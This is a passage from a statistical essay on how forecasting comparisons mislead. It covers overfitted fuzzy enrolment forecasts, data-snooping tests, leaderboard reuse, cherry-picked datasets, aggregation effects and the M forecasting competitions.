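|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 16,807 | 17,046 | 16,919 |
| 1987 | 16,859 | 18,007 | 18,150 |
| 1980 | 16,919 | 16,400 | 16,388 |

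Chen's 1996 rules forecast 16,833 after all three years. The search instead gave each of these years its own interval. The resulting rules forecast that a university with 16,859 students will gain 1,148 the next year, while one with 60 more will lose 519. Another boundary separates the 1990 and 1991 enrolments, which differ by nine students. Nine of the 14 intervals contain a single year.

The printed forecasts also contain enough information to apply these rules to later years. From 1993 to 2004, with any enrolment above the old maximum counted in the top interval, the rules' MSE is about 738,000, or 44 times the published figure. Chen's rules, frozen in 1992, had an MSE of 527,924 over the same years, and the naive forecast had 226,038. The search had cut the in-sample MSE to 4 per cent of Chen's, but on the unseen years the MSE was 40 per cent higher than Chen's. Only the 2004 forecast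 starts from an enrolment outside the old range, and without it the MSEs are about 614,000 for these rules, 368,000 for Chen's and 204,000 for the naive forecast.

Radmehr and Gharneh's lowest error comes from a version that uses the previous nine labels, so it can forecast only the 13 years from 1980 to 1992. It has 13 free boundaries to fit 13 targets. As in Chen's high-order method of 2002, only rounding error remains, and the search can reduce it by centring an interval on each enrolment. The MSE is 159 and the largest error is 31 students. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm had already reached MSEs of 1,101 and 234 in the same way.

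### The luckiest of many equally good methods

Luck can produce a winner without any tuning. Suppose that a number of researchers each design one honest forecasting method, which uses no later data, and compare it with the naive forecast on the 21 benchmark years. Suppose also that all the methods are exactly as accurate as the naive forecast in the long run. Their MSEs will still differ from the naive forecast's by chance. If the standard error of the difference is 93,123, as it was for Chen's method, and chance differences follow a normal distribution, the luckiest method will on average look this good:

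| Methods tried | Lead of the luckiest, in standard errors | Apparent gain in MSE | Gain as a share of the naive MSE | Chance that at least one looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 143,000 | 37% | 22% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 234,000 | 60% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 302,000 | 78% | almost 100% |

Each of these methods has a 2.5 per cent chance of beating the naive forecast significantly, so with 100 methods the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. The figures in the row for 1,000 methods are rough, because the normal distribution approximates such extreme results poorly when there are only 21 years of data.

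If journals print only new records, they can turn this luck into apparent progress. The second of a series of equally good methods has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records among K methods is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

which is about 5.2 for 100 methods. A reader who saw only those papers would see the first method and then about four improvements on it, each with a lower error than the last, although the hundredth method was no better than the first. Failed attempts rarely reach print, so a reader usually can't tell how large K was.

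The calculation treats the methods as independent, so its result is a rough upper limit. Because similar methods tend to be lucky in the same years, a hundred variants of one idea have far fewer than a hundred separate chances to win by luck. If the gains of any two methods have a correlation of ρ, the average lead of the luckiest is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Some correlation is unavoidable because every gain is measured against the same naive forecast. Even two methods with unrelated errors would have gains with a correlation of about one half, if their squared errors vary as much as the naive forecast's. That correlation reduces the lead of the best of 100 methods from 234,000 to 165,000. At a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for methods that differ only by small changes to one set of rules, the lead is 74,000.

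Correlation doesn't remove the luck that similar methods share. If enrolment between 1971 and 1992 happened to suit one family of methods, all the methods in that family would look good.

A directed search can exceed these figures. Radmehr and Gharneh's 14 intervals beat the naive forecast by about 371,000, more than the luckiest of 1,000 independent methods would on average, because each step of the search started from boundaries that already fitted the data well.

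### Tests that take account of every attempt

Economists have worked on this problem for decades because they face it constantly. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, uses the term data snooping for using the same data more than once to choose a model or to draw conclusions. White considers it practically unavoidable with time series, since "typically only a single history measuring a given phenomenon of interest is available". The paper's Reality Check tests whether the best of many methods is really better than a benchmark:

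1. List every method that anyone tried, including the failures, and choose a benchmark such as the naive forecast.
2. For each method, subtract its squared error from the benchmark's in every test year, and average the results to get the method's gain.
3. Note the largest gain.
4. Make an artificial history of the same length by drawing runs of consecutive years at random, with the same years for all the methods. Years can appear more than once.
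5. Compute each method's gain in the artificial history and subtract its real gain from it. The remainder is pure chance variation around zero.
6. Note the largest remainder, and repeat steps 4 to 6 a few thousand times.

The significance level is the share of artificial maxima that are at least as large as the real one. Since all the methods share the artificial years, the test allows for correlation between them, and ten copies of one method count as one attempt. The procedure also works with long lists of methods. White considered 3,654 forecasting methods.

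A researcher can weaken the Reality Check, carelessly or deliberately, by adding erratic, useless methods to the list. These make the artificial maxima larger, so a good method is harder to detect. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, makes two changes to prevent this. It divides each gain by its standard error, so that erratic methods no longer dominate. It also keeps any method that is clearly worse than the benchmark at a disadvantage in the artificial histories, instead of moving its average gain up to zero. A method counts as clearly worse if it trails the benchmark by more than √(2 ln ln T) standard errors, where T is the number of forecasts. For 21 forecasts, that is about 1.5 standard errors.

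Researchers can run such tests with arch, a free Python package. Its references also include a 2005 procedure by Romano and Wolf, which identifies the individual methods that beat the benchmark, and the model confidence set of Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), which keeps all the methods that the data cannot distinguish from the best.

The Bonferroni correction is rougher and divides the significance level by the number of methods. With 100 methods tried on the enrolments, each must pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 per cent level, so the winner must beat the naive forecast by 3.85 standard errors instead of 1.72. As the standard error is 93,123, the winner would have to reduce the MSE by about 359,000, or 92 per cent of the naive forecast's MSE. The Reality Check would probably require a smaller gain because it allows for correlation between the methods, but hardly one small enough for an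 ordinary forecasting method to achieve.

A complete list of attempts is also hard to get. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data‐Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, addressed this problem for rules that tell investors when to buy and sell shares. They expanded the 26 rules examined in an earlier study to the full set from which those rules might have come, and tested them all on 100 years of daily data. One could similarly list every combination of interval number, rule type and number of past labels for fuzzy methods, but 21 yearly errors would provide a much weaker test than a century of daily data, because an artificial history made from so few years contains mostly the same few large errors in a different order.

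### Choosing settings before each forecast

Nested validation deals with tuning by a single author. The researcher treats the choice of settings as part of the method and repeats it before every forecast. To forecast 1988, for example, the researcher sets aside all data after 1987, runs a rolling-origin test of each candidate number of intervals on 1982 to 1987, and uses the number with the lowest error to make a single forecast. The researcher then repeats the procedure for 1989 with one more year of data. Each error in the final MSE therefore comes from a year that played no part in choosing the settings for that forecast.

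With only six forecast errors to go on, the procedure would often pick a poor setting. A planner with a short history would have the same difficulty, so the reported MSE should include the effect of these poor choices. Simulated annealing could run inside such a procedure unchanged.

Nested validation can't prevent researchers from using what they already know about the series. Anyone designing a method today can see that enrolment jumped in 1988. Researchers who dislike the nested result can also change the method and run everything again, which turns the outer years into tuning data too.

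### Publishing only clear improvements

An organiser can limit what people learn from shared test data. Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests, hides the test answers and shows contestants their scores on part of them, but contestants can still adapt their entries to those scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack that takes no skill. For yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. Each kept list matches the scored answers slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority combines these small advantages. In their simulation, the final list looked much better than guessing on the 4,000 answers used for the scoreboard but was no better than guessing on another 8,000.

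Their remedy, the Ladder, compares each entry with the best so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set margin, the scoreboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the scoreboard keeps showing the old best, so the contestant learns very little from a small improvement that may be luck. A second version has no set margin and requires the entry to beat the best so far by more than one standard error of the difference. Under a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder, the score stayed within the range expected from the best of so many random lists.

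The Ladder does little harm to honest contestants. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. They also compared the ten leading entries on 8,400 test examples that had not influenced the public ranking. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the other nine differed significantly from the first. The order at the top of a ranking can therefore be mostly noise even with thousands of test cases.

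On the enrolments, the second version of the Ladder would list a method with errors as variable as Chen's as better than the naive forecast only if its MSE were below about 295,000. That is still a lenient threshold, corresponding to a significance level of about 15 per cent. A bigger problem is that the Ladder works only if contestants cannot see the answers, and every enrolment paper prints them in a table. The Ladder also works less well if one contestant uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

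### Why large test sets survive reuse

The number of test cases matters far more than the number of methods, as long as nobody adapts the methods to the test data. Blum and Hardt's starting point is a bound that follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For k methods and n test cases, the probability that any method's average loss on the test data differs from its true average by more than ε is at most

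2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

ε = √[ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n)]

The results below are fractions of the loss range, the distance between the smallest and largest possible loss.

| Methods fixed in advance | 21 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 0.030 |

The bound assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss has a fixed range, and that nobody used the test data to design the methods. The enrolment data violate all three assumptions. Enrolments in consecutive years are related, squared errors have no upper limit, and the authors knew the data. Even if we ignore this and set the range at two million, just above Chen's largest squared error, the bound for 100 methods is about 890,000, more than twice the naive forecast's MSE. This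 worst-case bound is very conservative, but it is tight enough to be useful with 10,000 cases.

Machine learning researchers have used some test sets thousands of times, and many expected the published results to be badly inflated. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the order of the models hardly changed.

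If reuse had caused the drops, the newest models' scores should have dropped most, because their designers had the longest time to adapt them to the old images. Instead, a model that scored one point higher than another on the old test set typically scored about 1.1 points higher on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points higher for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

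Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Most of the exceptions had test sets that were very small or that organisers had split unevenly. One had 400 public test examples and 100 for the final ranking. For contests scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

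Tuning on the test set may be fairly harmless too, if the search is modest. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the setting that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test data. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test data raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, and the two choices matched in nearly half the runs. On MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points and the choices matched in 12 per cent of the runs. The rankings barely changed on any benchmark.

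Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers can tune on the test set if they disclose it. Their results support this when everyone tunes in the same way, with 30 random settings and large test sets. They did not test directed searches, the combined effect of many research groups or the prediction of numerical quantities, all of which the enrolment literature involves.

Similarity between models also helps to explain the good results. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, examined 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with 62 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. The best-of-K figures are only rough upper limits for the same reason. Fuzzy methods are often similar too, but their standard error is far larger.

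*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) showed that the Ladder's protection can weaken, even for large benchmarks, when there are several criteria, because many more entries can then be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of tests for language models. When the scoreboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker's entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49 per cent of trials on average. When the scoreboard showed separate scores for each task, the figure was 95 per cent. These were deliberate attacks, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Enrolment researchers also have several ways to be best, since they can choose the error measure, the number of intervals and the number of past labels.

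Automated research does the same kind of directed search on a larger scale. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examines AI agents that modify themselves and use a benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Even with 10,000 test items, one of the approaches it compares wrongly promoted 71 changes, although its true performance also improved considerably. A search guided by a large test set can therefore improve overall even when many of its individual steps are mistakes.

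Another way to judge a method is by the length of its description. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies AI research agents, discusses a proposal by Arora and Zhang to estimate overfitting from the amount of information needed to describe a model to an imagined referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test data. One sentence is enough to describe the naive forecast, but describing the first of Radmehr and Gharneh's two methods would require listing 13 boundaries, some of them exact to within a few students, to reproduce 21 enrolments approximately.

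## Experiments that vary the choice of data

A method can also score better than others because its author tested it on data that happen to suit it. To find out how much this matters, several groups of researchers have scored the same methods on different data. With the enrolment data alone, researchers can vary little except the period, but changing the period was enough to change how the half-change rule compared with the naive forecast.

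### How many methods a selector can make look best

Authors who introduce a neural network for forecasting usually test it on several datasets, each of which may contain one series or thousands. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical number of datasets at three to six and examines how many methods an author could present as the best by choosing which datasets to use.

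They compared thirteen methods, of which seven were classical, such as ARIMA, and six were neural networks. Their data cover tourism, traffic, retail sales and other subjects, and range from a single hourly series to a collection of 48,000 monthly ones. They give the number of datasets as thirteen, but their table lists fourteen. They measured accuracy by the symmetric percentage error, which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value. For Chen's enrolment forecast for 1976, this error is 689 / ((16,000 + 15,311) / 2), or 4.4 per cent.

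Roque and colleagues ranked the methods on every possible set of a given number of datasets, then looked for the sets on which each method ranked highest. Thirteen datasets make 715 sets of four, and an author could report a method as the best if it comes first on any of them.

| Datasets chosen | Methods that can come first | Methods that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
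| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | – | 77% (10 of 13) |

A temporal convolutional network, one of the neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet someone choosing the data can find six datasets on which it comes first overall. Informer, another neural network, can come first overall on a set of five. NHITS, also a neural network, and exponential smoothing, a classical method, had the best median ranks, but they fell to tenth and twelfth place on their worst datasets.

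The percentages measure how many methods someone could present as the best by choosing the datasets deliberately. Each set of four datasets has only one winner, but a method counts towards the 46 per cent if it wins just one of the 715 possible sets. The figure is therefore not the share of papers that name the wrong winner, or the chance that an honest author will do so. Calculating how often a random choice of four misleads would require knowing how many sets each method wins. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for both deliberate and random choices of a few datasets, so they aren't accusing anyone of dishonesty.

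The same figures are evidence that the methods differ in quality. If all thirteen had been equally accurate, someone choosing the data could probably have found four favourable datasets for nearly every one of them. But seven of the thirteen don't come first on any set of four.

According to the abstract, testing on six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40 per cent. The paper does not derive this figure, but it may refer to a fall from seven to four in the number of methods that can come first, which would be a reduction of 43 per cent. If so, it measures how many methods someone could make look best by choosing the datasets, and the risk for an author who chooses them honestly might fall by more or less. Some reduction is inevitable because only one method can come first on the full collection.

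### A bad idea that wins on twenty datasets

Researchers who classify time series, for example by sorting recordings of heartbeats into types, have the same problem. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated it in *The UCR Time Series Archive* with an idea they knew to be bad. Their archive, at the University of California, Riverside, then held 85 datasets. A standard baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. Dau and colleagues deleted the first quarter of every series and applied the baseline to the rest. They named this "First Quarter Truncation" and wrote a mock results section for it.

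The truncated version has a lower error rate than the original on all twenty datasets in the mock section, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points. A sign test on this result gives a significance level of about two in a million. If a win requires an error rate at least one percentage point lower, the truncated version wins on 19 of the full 85 datasets and draws or loses on the other 66. On one dataset, derived from medical images, its accuracy is 23 points lower than the original's.

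Nineteen of the twenty datasets chosen for the mock section meet the one-point threshold. These are all the wins in the archive, and the twentieth dataset narrowly misses the threshold. Twenty datasets drawn at random would have included four or five wins on average. The sign test does not account for how the datasets were chosen.

Dau and colleagues quote published papers that used 11, 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without giving a reason. They stress that the researchers may have done nothing wrong, but an outsider cannot tell whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after seeing the results. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers could use the archive only after informally pledging to test on all its datasets, but some then tested on only a few.

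Dau and colleagues accept testing on a subset of datasets if researchers justify the choice. They praise one group for explaining that it used 17 datasets because its algorithm was slow and these datasets had relatively few cases. Their own demonstration is a deliberately extreme case. It shows that selection can make a worthless change look useful, but not how common such selection is.

### Small sets chosen without seeing the results

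Even randomly chosen data can give misleading results. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers drew 20 random subsets of each size from a benchmark with 190 variables and scored the same models on all of them. With 10 to 40 variables, about the size of most existing benchmarks of this kind, the models' ranges of error overlapped heavily, and the apparent ranking could change substantially from one subset to another.

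The ranking became steadier as the subsets grew. The design guarantees part of this improvement, because any two subsets of 180 variables share at least 170. Testing how well the full ranking holds elsewhere would require a separate collection of variables.

A small set of datasets can still represent a larger one quite well. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tried to reproduce the ranking of 35 classifiers on 112 time series datasets from a few of those datasets. One of their procedures starts with an unusual dataset and keeps adding the one least like those already chosen. It compares datasets by features of their series, without using the classifiers' results. With the best selection strategy, five datasets were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

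With 35 methods, a correlation of 0.95 still allows a typical method to move about three places in the ranking. Five datasets may therefore be enough to separate strong methods from weak ones, but not to name a single winner. Random sets of 2 to 20 datasets also did fairly well. Their average correlation with the full ranking was about 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the best strategy.

The strategies helped much less with recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. There, random selection preserved the order at least as well as any of the strategies, and a typical strategy needed 15 of the 30 datasets to reach a correlation of 0.90. These results do not justify the enrolment comparisons, because every set in the study contained at least two datasets.

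### What authors do in practice

Authors may get a flattering result without searching hundreds of combinations, which few would do. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients. They used either all 18 of the original study's datasets or about half of them, selected by a defensible criterion such as the number of patients, which gave nine choices of data. Combining these with two accuracy measures, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of combining results across datasets gave 288 analyses.

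Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four more came second at best. The researchers also imitated a less determined author, who changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favoured method most. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 of the 13 needed at most two changes. The choice of datasets and accuracy measure affected the rankings most.

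*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) compared real authors' claims about their new methods for preparing a type of genetic data for analysis with the results of later tests. Nineteen pairs of methods had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one later paper by authors with no stake in either. The newer method won 18 of the 19 introductory comparisons, or 94.7 per cent. It won 64.3 per cent of the later comparisons, with ties counting as half a win.

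The newer methods therefore seem to be better on average, though far less consistently than the papers introducing them suggest. Buchka and colleagues could not separate the selective choice of data from other causes, such as researchers taking more care to find bugs in their own method than in a rival's. They also had to interpret some ambiguous charts, and knew which paper each one came from.

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) examined the causes more closely in a smaller experiment. They took two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task, and tested each method using the datasets, competing methods and performance measures from the other's paper. Three of the four methods did worse than in their own papers, mainly because the datasets were different, even though both papers in one pair had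 taken the same types of data from the same source.

The experimenters did not suspect the original authors of rigging their tests, although they could not rule it out. The results could also arise because people who are new to a method choose worse settings for it, or because the method is meant for slightly different data. The experiment covered only four methods, so it can't show how common each cause is. No study described here measures how often authors select data on purpose. Measuring that would require a record of the tests they ran but did not report.

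It is an unlikely explanation for the enrolment papers, since most of their authors inherited the series from earlier ones.

### One total or 1,887 customers

Researchers also choose the level at which they aggregate their data. Islam and Mohammed tested how this level affects the rankings of forecasting methods, using sales from an online marketplace, and found far more significant differences for individual customers than for the market total. They had monthly sales by customer for 67 months, from January 2021 to July 2026, and forecast six months ahead from successive dates. They scored forecasts for 1,887 customers with enough history.

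The firm's baseline forecast is sales in the same month of the previous year, adjusted for recent momentum. It ranked second of 19 methods on the market total but 23rd of 25 on individual customers. Whether a manager would keep or replace the baseline would therefore depend on which result they saw.

The two comparisons differed in more than the level. The one for customers included six extra methods, used eight forecast dates instead of 22 and relied on a different error measure. It also counted every customer equally, whereas large customers dominate the total. Islam and Mohammed checked these differences separately:

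| What they scored | Rank of the firm's baseline |
|---|---|
| Market total, original comparison | 2 of 19 |
| Market total, shared methods and dates | 2 of 19 |
| Customers, original comparison | 23 of 25 |
| Customers, shared methods and dates | 17 of 19 |
| Customers, weighted by average monthly sales | 20 of 25 |

Scoring the total with the error measure used for customers moved the baseline up to first place. Repeating the experiment with forecasts twelve months ahead left the ranking for customers almost unchanged. Therefore, none of these differences can explain most of the reversal.

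The baseline's exact rank on the total is less certain. In another of their calculations, with a slightly different set of forecasts, it ranked second on one measure and fifth on two others. In the original comparison, ten methods were significantly worse than the baseline, and the other eight did not differ significantly from it.

To see what happens between the two levels, Islam and Mohammed divided all 5,779 customers into groups and forecast each group's total. They grouped the customers once by size and once at random. The ranks below are out of 19 and are based on percentage error.

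| Number of groups | Customers per group | Baseline's rank, sorted by size | Baseline's rank, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 6 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 10 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 15 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

When customers were grouped by size, the baseline lost most of its advantage as soon as there were five groups. Random groups each get a share of the large customers, so their totals stay smooth up to a larger number of groups and the baseline loses its advantage more slowly.

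The likely reason is that fluctuations in individual customers' orders partly cancel when they are added together. In a typical month the market total moves by 7 per cent of its average level, while the median customer moves by 32 per cent. Last year's figure for the same month predicts a smooth seasonal total well. For one customer, that figure may reflect a single large order that the customer won't repeat, so methods that average over more months have an advantage.

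The customers' movements only partly cancel out. If 1,887 equally large customers each moved by 32 per cent independently, their total would move by only about 0.7 per cent. The total actually moves by 7 per cent because a few large customers have more weight in it and because any movements the customers share do not cancel.

The best method also depended on the kind of customer. N-HiTS did best for customers with smooth demand, and DeepAR, another neural network, did best for those with erratic or lumpy demand. IMAPA, a classical method designed for intermittent demand, did best for customers with many months without sales.

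### The same effect in other data

Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on public data from the M5 forecasting competition, which contain about 30,000 sales series for single items in Walmart stores. A baseline of the same form ranked first of seven methods on total sales but last on the individual series, where all six other methods beat it significantly. When five pretrained models were added, it ranked second of twelve on the total and again last on the individual series. Some of these models may have been trained on the M5 data, which could inflate their results, but the baseline ranked last even before they were added.

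The effect should be weaker when the individual series are already smooth, because adding them up then cancels less noise. Islam and Mohammed tested this on 304 monthly series of Australian tourism. The baseline ranked first of seven methods on the national total and last on the individual series, where only one of its six rivals beat it significantly. The small number of series doesn't seem to explain why so few did. When Islam and Mohammed cut the M5 data to 304 series, between three and six of the six rivals still beat the baseline significantly.

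Adding series together can also make a ranking less repeatable. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) compared rankings of the competition's top 50 entries on two random halves of the M5 series, each with about 15,000 series, for 76 different splits. With a scaled absolute error, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.99 for individual items but only 0.71 for the grand total. The lowest average was 0.58, for the totals of states and stores.

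The competition's official measure combined twelve levels and gave more weight to series with higher sales value. Under that measure, the correlation between the top five entries' rankings on the two halves was only 0.29. These entries were the best of a large field and probably close in accuracy, so small differences in the data could reorder them. Hewamalage and colleagues expect broader conclusions, such as the success of methods based on decision trees, to hold.

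They also compared the first 14 days of the test period with the last 14. On the official measure, the correlation for the top 50 entries was −0.14, so a good rank in the first fortnight did not predict a good rank in the second. Part of the difference may arise because the second fortnight is further ahead and some methods forecast better at short range. For individual items, however, the correlation on the scaled absolute error was still 0.91, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

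A university's enrolment is also a total of new and returning students from many departments, and the numbers in these groups can move in opposite directions. Even with a reliable ranking of methods for the total, a planner would not know which method to use for first-year chemistry. The right level to forecast depends on the user, since a finance office may need the total while a department needs its own numbers.

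### When almost every difference is significant

Testing on thousands of series solves the problem of low statistical power, but it makes significance less informative, because even very small differences become significant. If the errors were independent, a difference between two methods would have to reach about 0.18 standard deviations of the loss differential to be significant at the 5 per cent level with the 126 errors that Islam and Mohammed had for the total. With their 66,068 errors for customers, it would have to reach only about 0.008 standard deviations.

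On the enrolments, the MSEs of Chen's method and the naive forecast differ by 19,663, or 0.046 standard deviations. With 66,068 independent errors instead of 21, a gap of the same relative size would raise the t-statistic from 0.21 to about 12. That would be overwhelming evidence that a difference exists, but the MSEs would still differ by only 5 per cent.

Islam and Mohammed warn that in a large enough panel "everything is significant". In their own panel, 23 of the 24 comparisons with the baseline were significant. The exception was the comparison with a linear trend, even though the trend's average scaled error was 17 per cent lower than the baseline's. The test used absolute errors, and on these two other methods did significantly worse than the baseline, although their average scaled errors were also lower.

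They recommend also reporting the gaps between the methods' average ranks, relative to a critical difference that they believe is not distorted by a larger number of series. But the critical difference also depends on the amount of data. It rose from 0.37 to 0.92 rank places when they kept only one forecast date per customer. The size of the improvement is easier to interpret. DeepAR, the best method for individual customers, had an average scaled error of 0.806, which is 26 per cent lower than the baseline's 1.090.

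The 66,068 errors all come from one firm's customers. They are enough to show which methods did better at that firm, but adding more of its customers would provide little evidence about other firms. Both authors work for the firm, which approved the publication. Outsiders can't check the main results because the sales data are private. However, the authors released their code, so anyone can rerun the M5 comparison.

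## Competitions and other comparisons over many series

A researcher needs series from many universities or firms to support a claim about a kind of series, such as yearly enrolments or monthly sales. Unrelated series each have their own trend, noise and one-off events, so each is a separate test of the forecasting methods. A large collection therefore shows how often one method beats another, and by how much.

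A method that is better on average can easily do worse on a single series. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared TimesFM-3, a pretrained model that Google released in August 2026, with older methods on 1,000 monthly series, forecasting 18 months ahead from up to three dates in each series. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the number of independent series that a sign test would need to detect such a difference with 80 per cent power.

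| Rival method | TimesFM-3's average error | Series on which TimesFM-3 was better | Series needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive forecast | 29% lower | 80.1% | about 20 |
| Theta | 6% lower | 56.8% | about 420 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 4% lower | 54.1% | about 1,160 |

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving recent ones the most weight, and Theta combines exponential smoothing with a straight line. A researcher who compared TimesFM-3 with Theta on one of these series, chosen at random, would have had a more than 40% chance of preferring the method with the higher average error across all the series.

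### From 111 series to 100,000

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series and found that simple methods did well against sophisticated ones such as ARIMA. Many statisticians did not believe the result. Hyndman recounts in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that Chris Chatfield suggested they were more comfortable with simple procedures than with ARIMA. The objection is fair in principle, because a researcher who runs every method may run some of them badly. Bisht and Kumar may have run two of the methods they compared with their own badly on the enrolment data.

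Makridakis and Hibon responded with a competition, M1, in which other forecasters submitted forecasts from methods they knew well. Five more competitions have followed. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021), a review of 17 competitions by some of their organisers, gives the details of the first five reported below.

| Study | Year | Series | What kept the future values from the forecasters |
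|---|---|---|---|
| Makridakis and Hibon | 1979 | 111 | Nothing; the researchers ran every method themselves |
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | Organisers held back the end of each series |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 | Most of the values did not exist yet |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | Organisers held back the end of each series |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | Organisers held back the end of each series |
| M5 | 2020 | 30,490 | Organisers held back the end of each series |
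| M6 | 2022–23 | 100 shares and funds | The values did not exist yet |

In M1, M3, M4 and M5, participants received only the earlier part of each series, and the organisers scored the forecasts against the rest. For yearly series this meant forecasting six years ahead. The design rules out the leaks in the enrolment papers because participants could not use the held-out values to build their methods. Its main weakness is that it tests each series over only one period. The organisers list this as a drawback of M5, where the test period was 28 days.

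M1 compared 15 methods and nine variations of them. According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M1 competition* page, complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and combinations of methods were, on average, more accurate than the methods they combined. The ranking also depended on the error measure and on how far ahead the forecasts went. Newbold, an early researcher in the field, objected in 1983 to settling such a complex question with a single competition.

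In M3 the best methods included Theta and ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses automatically between exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Theta seemed complicated at first, but Hyndman and Billah later showed that it was equivalent to averaging a linear regression and a simple form of exponential smoothing. Theta was much more accurate than ARIMA on yearly data. *Adaptive Fuzzy Time Series Forecasting via Partially Asymmetric Convolution and Sub-Sliding Window Fusion* (Li, 2025) reports average absolute errors on M3's yearly series of 957 for Theta and 1,416 for ARIMA.

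The only neural network in M3 did relatively poorly. In 2006 Sven Crone organised another competition, NN3, to attract more neural networks. It used 111 of M3's monthly series and drew over 60 algorithms, but none outperformed the original M3 entrants. Hyndman attributed this to the series being too short to fit a good neural network, since the longest had only 126 values.

The winning method in M4, by Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes its win as the first time a neural model outperformed traditional methods. On Ebrahim and colleagues' 1,000 M4 series, Smyl's method had a symmetric percentage error of 7.98 per cent, compared with 8.59 per cent for Theta and 9.22 per cent for a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment.

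The top two M4 entries both used cross-learning, fitting one model to many series so that the forecast for each series can use patterns in the others. Cross-learning also did well on M5's Walmart sales data. In *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard found that combinations of cross-learning models also tended to win the six Kaggle contests they reviewed.

Makridakis and colleagues conclude that M4 and M5 reversed the old finding about simple methods. But this doesn't show that a complicated method will do well on 22 enrolments alone, because the winners could learn from thousands of other series. The earlier competitions tested methods that worked from one series at a time, as a fuzzy method does when it derives all its rules from one short series.

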